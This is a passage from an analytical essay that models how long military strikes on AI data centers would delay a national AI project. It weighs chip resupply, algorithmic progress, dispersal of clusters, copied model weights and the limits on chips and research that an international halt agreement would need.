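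The formula also assumes that the developer keeps its training run the same length, but the developer could train for longer. A run that would have taken one month on the full cluster would take five months on a fifth of the chips, so the strike would delay it by only four months. If the full cluster had needed six months, the surviving chips would need 30 months, and the developer would do better to wait for improved algorithms before starting. A strike therefore causes the longest delay when the project was already using nearly all the compute it could get.

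### New chips and borrowed chips

The delay is much shorter if the project can keep buying chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, Epoch AI, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Suppose a project's stock of chips had been growing at that rate, and its suppliers kept delivering what it had planned to buy. After t years, the deliveries would equal 2.5^t − 1 times the stock it had before the strike. They would replace the lost 80% in about eight months, even if algorithms did not improve. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the project would recover its old capability in about five months. It would also need somewhere to house and power the new chips, and arranging that could take longer than getting them.

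OpenAI has grown even faster. Its computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If an attack had then destroyed two-thirds of that capacity, OpenAI would still have had as much as it did 12 months earlier.

Replacing the chips at one destroyed site would now take only a small share of world output. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that rate, less than five days of Broadcom's output could replace the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s.

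A government could also take over chips that other companies were using. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. When a government backs a project, r in the formula should include every chip that the government can seize or rent. An attacker might therefore destroy a company's entire cluster and delay the project by only a few weeks.

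Cutting off new chips is realistic against most countries because there are few suppliers. Epoch AI tracks five large designers of AI chips, four American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese (Huawei), whose chips account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. A coalition that included both the United States and China could deny chips to almost any third country, but if China were the target, Huawei could keep supplying it.

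### Hiding what is left

Iran could put an enrichment plant under a mountain because thousands of centrifuges fit in a few halls and need little electricity. A gigawatt AI campus uses as much power as a city and turns nearly all of it into heat. Even if the chips were underground, much of the power and cooling equipment would have to stay on the surface, where bombs could reach it. The United Arab Emirates is nevertheless considering underground data centers, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

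Hiding a fifth of a cluster would be easier. With cooling, 20,000 H100s draw about 30 megawatts, which is ordinary for a commercial data center. The owner could also divide them among several buildings, though that would slow training. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the company could send its three supercomputers to different places because they work independently.

Dispersal would make a second strike less reliable. Suppose the surviving chips are spread equally over five sites, and an attacker has a 70% chance of finding each site, independently of the others. To destroy 80% of the chips again, it must find at least four sites, which it has about a 53% chance of doing. But an attacker can hit new sites before they open. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in the week after the Yandex strikes, Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still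 building.

AI programs have two other advantages over nuclear ones. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year, so a damaged program can wait until its remaining chips are enough, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb does not fall in this way. A developer can also copy a model's weights to as many places as it likes, whereas Iran cannot copy its enriched uranium, though the uranium may have survived the bombing.

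### Could one strike be enough?

Critics argue that a strike only delays an AI program. For an isolated strike, the model's results support this, since most plausible assumptions give a delay of between a few months and three years. Other developers might also catch up during the delay. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. On that estimate, a strike that stopped every American developer but left Chinese ones working would delay dangerous AI by around six months at most.

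Supporters can reply that nobody should rely on bombing alone. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would also control chips and research. Suppose the number of chips the project can use changes by a factor g each year. It will never regain its old capability through a training run of the same length if

g × a ≤ 1

If 10% of the chips fail every year and the project cannot replace them, g is 0.9, so algorithms can improve by at most 11% a year. That is an extremely strict limit on research, and it would have to hold worldwide because a method published in one country helps developers everywhere. It would also be harder to check than a limit on chips, since a small team can do research without a large building. Scher and colleagues propose checking it partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

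Even if looser limits allowed algorithmic progress of 20% a year, a project left with a fifth of its chips would need almost nine years to recover, provided it gained no more chips. That would be a long delay for one strike to cause, but Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades.

Chip controls and research limits would make further strikes unnecessary only if inspectors could find the surviving chips and keep them from being used for another forbidden training run. The project must also have no copy of a model that is already dangerous or would become so with a little more training. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because bombing and export controls can't get copied files back, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A coalition would therefore have to strike before the dangerous model existed.

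Most of these conditions depend on the government that has just been bombed. It would have to let inspectors in, or at least not stop them, and Iran's response to the strikes on its nuclear sites suggests that a government in this position might refuse. If it agreed to monitoring, the strike would have given time to reach an agreement that could replace force. Otherwise, the attackers would probably have to decide again within a year or two whether to strike.
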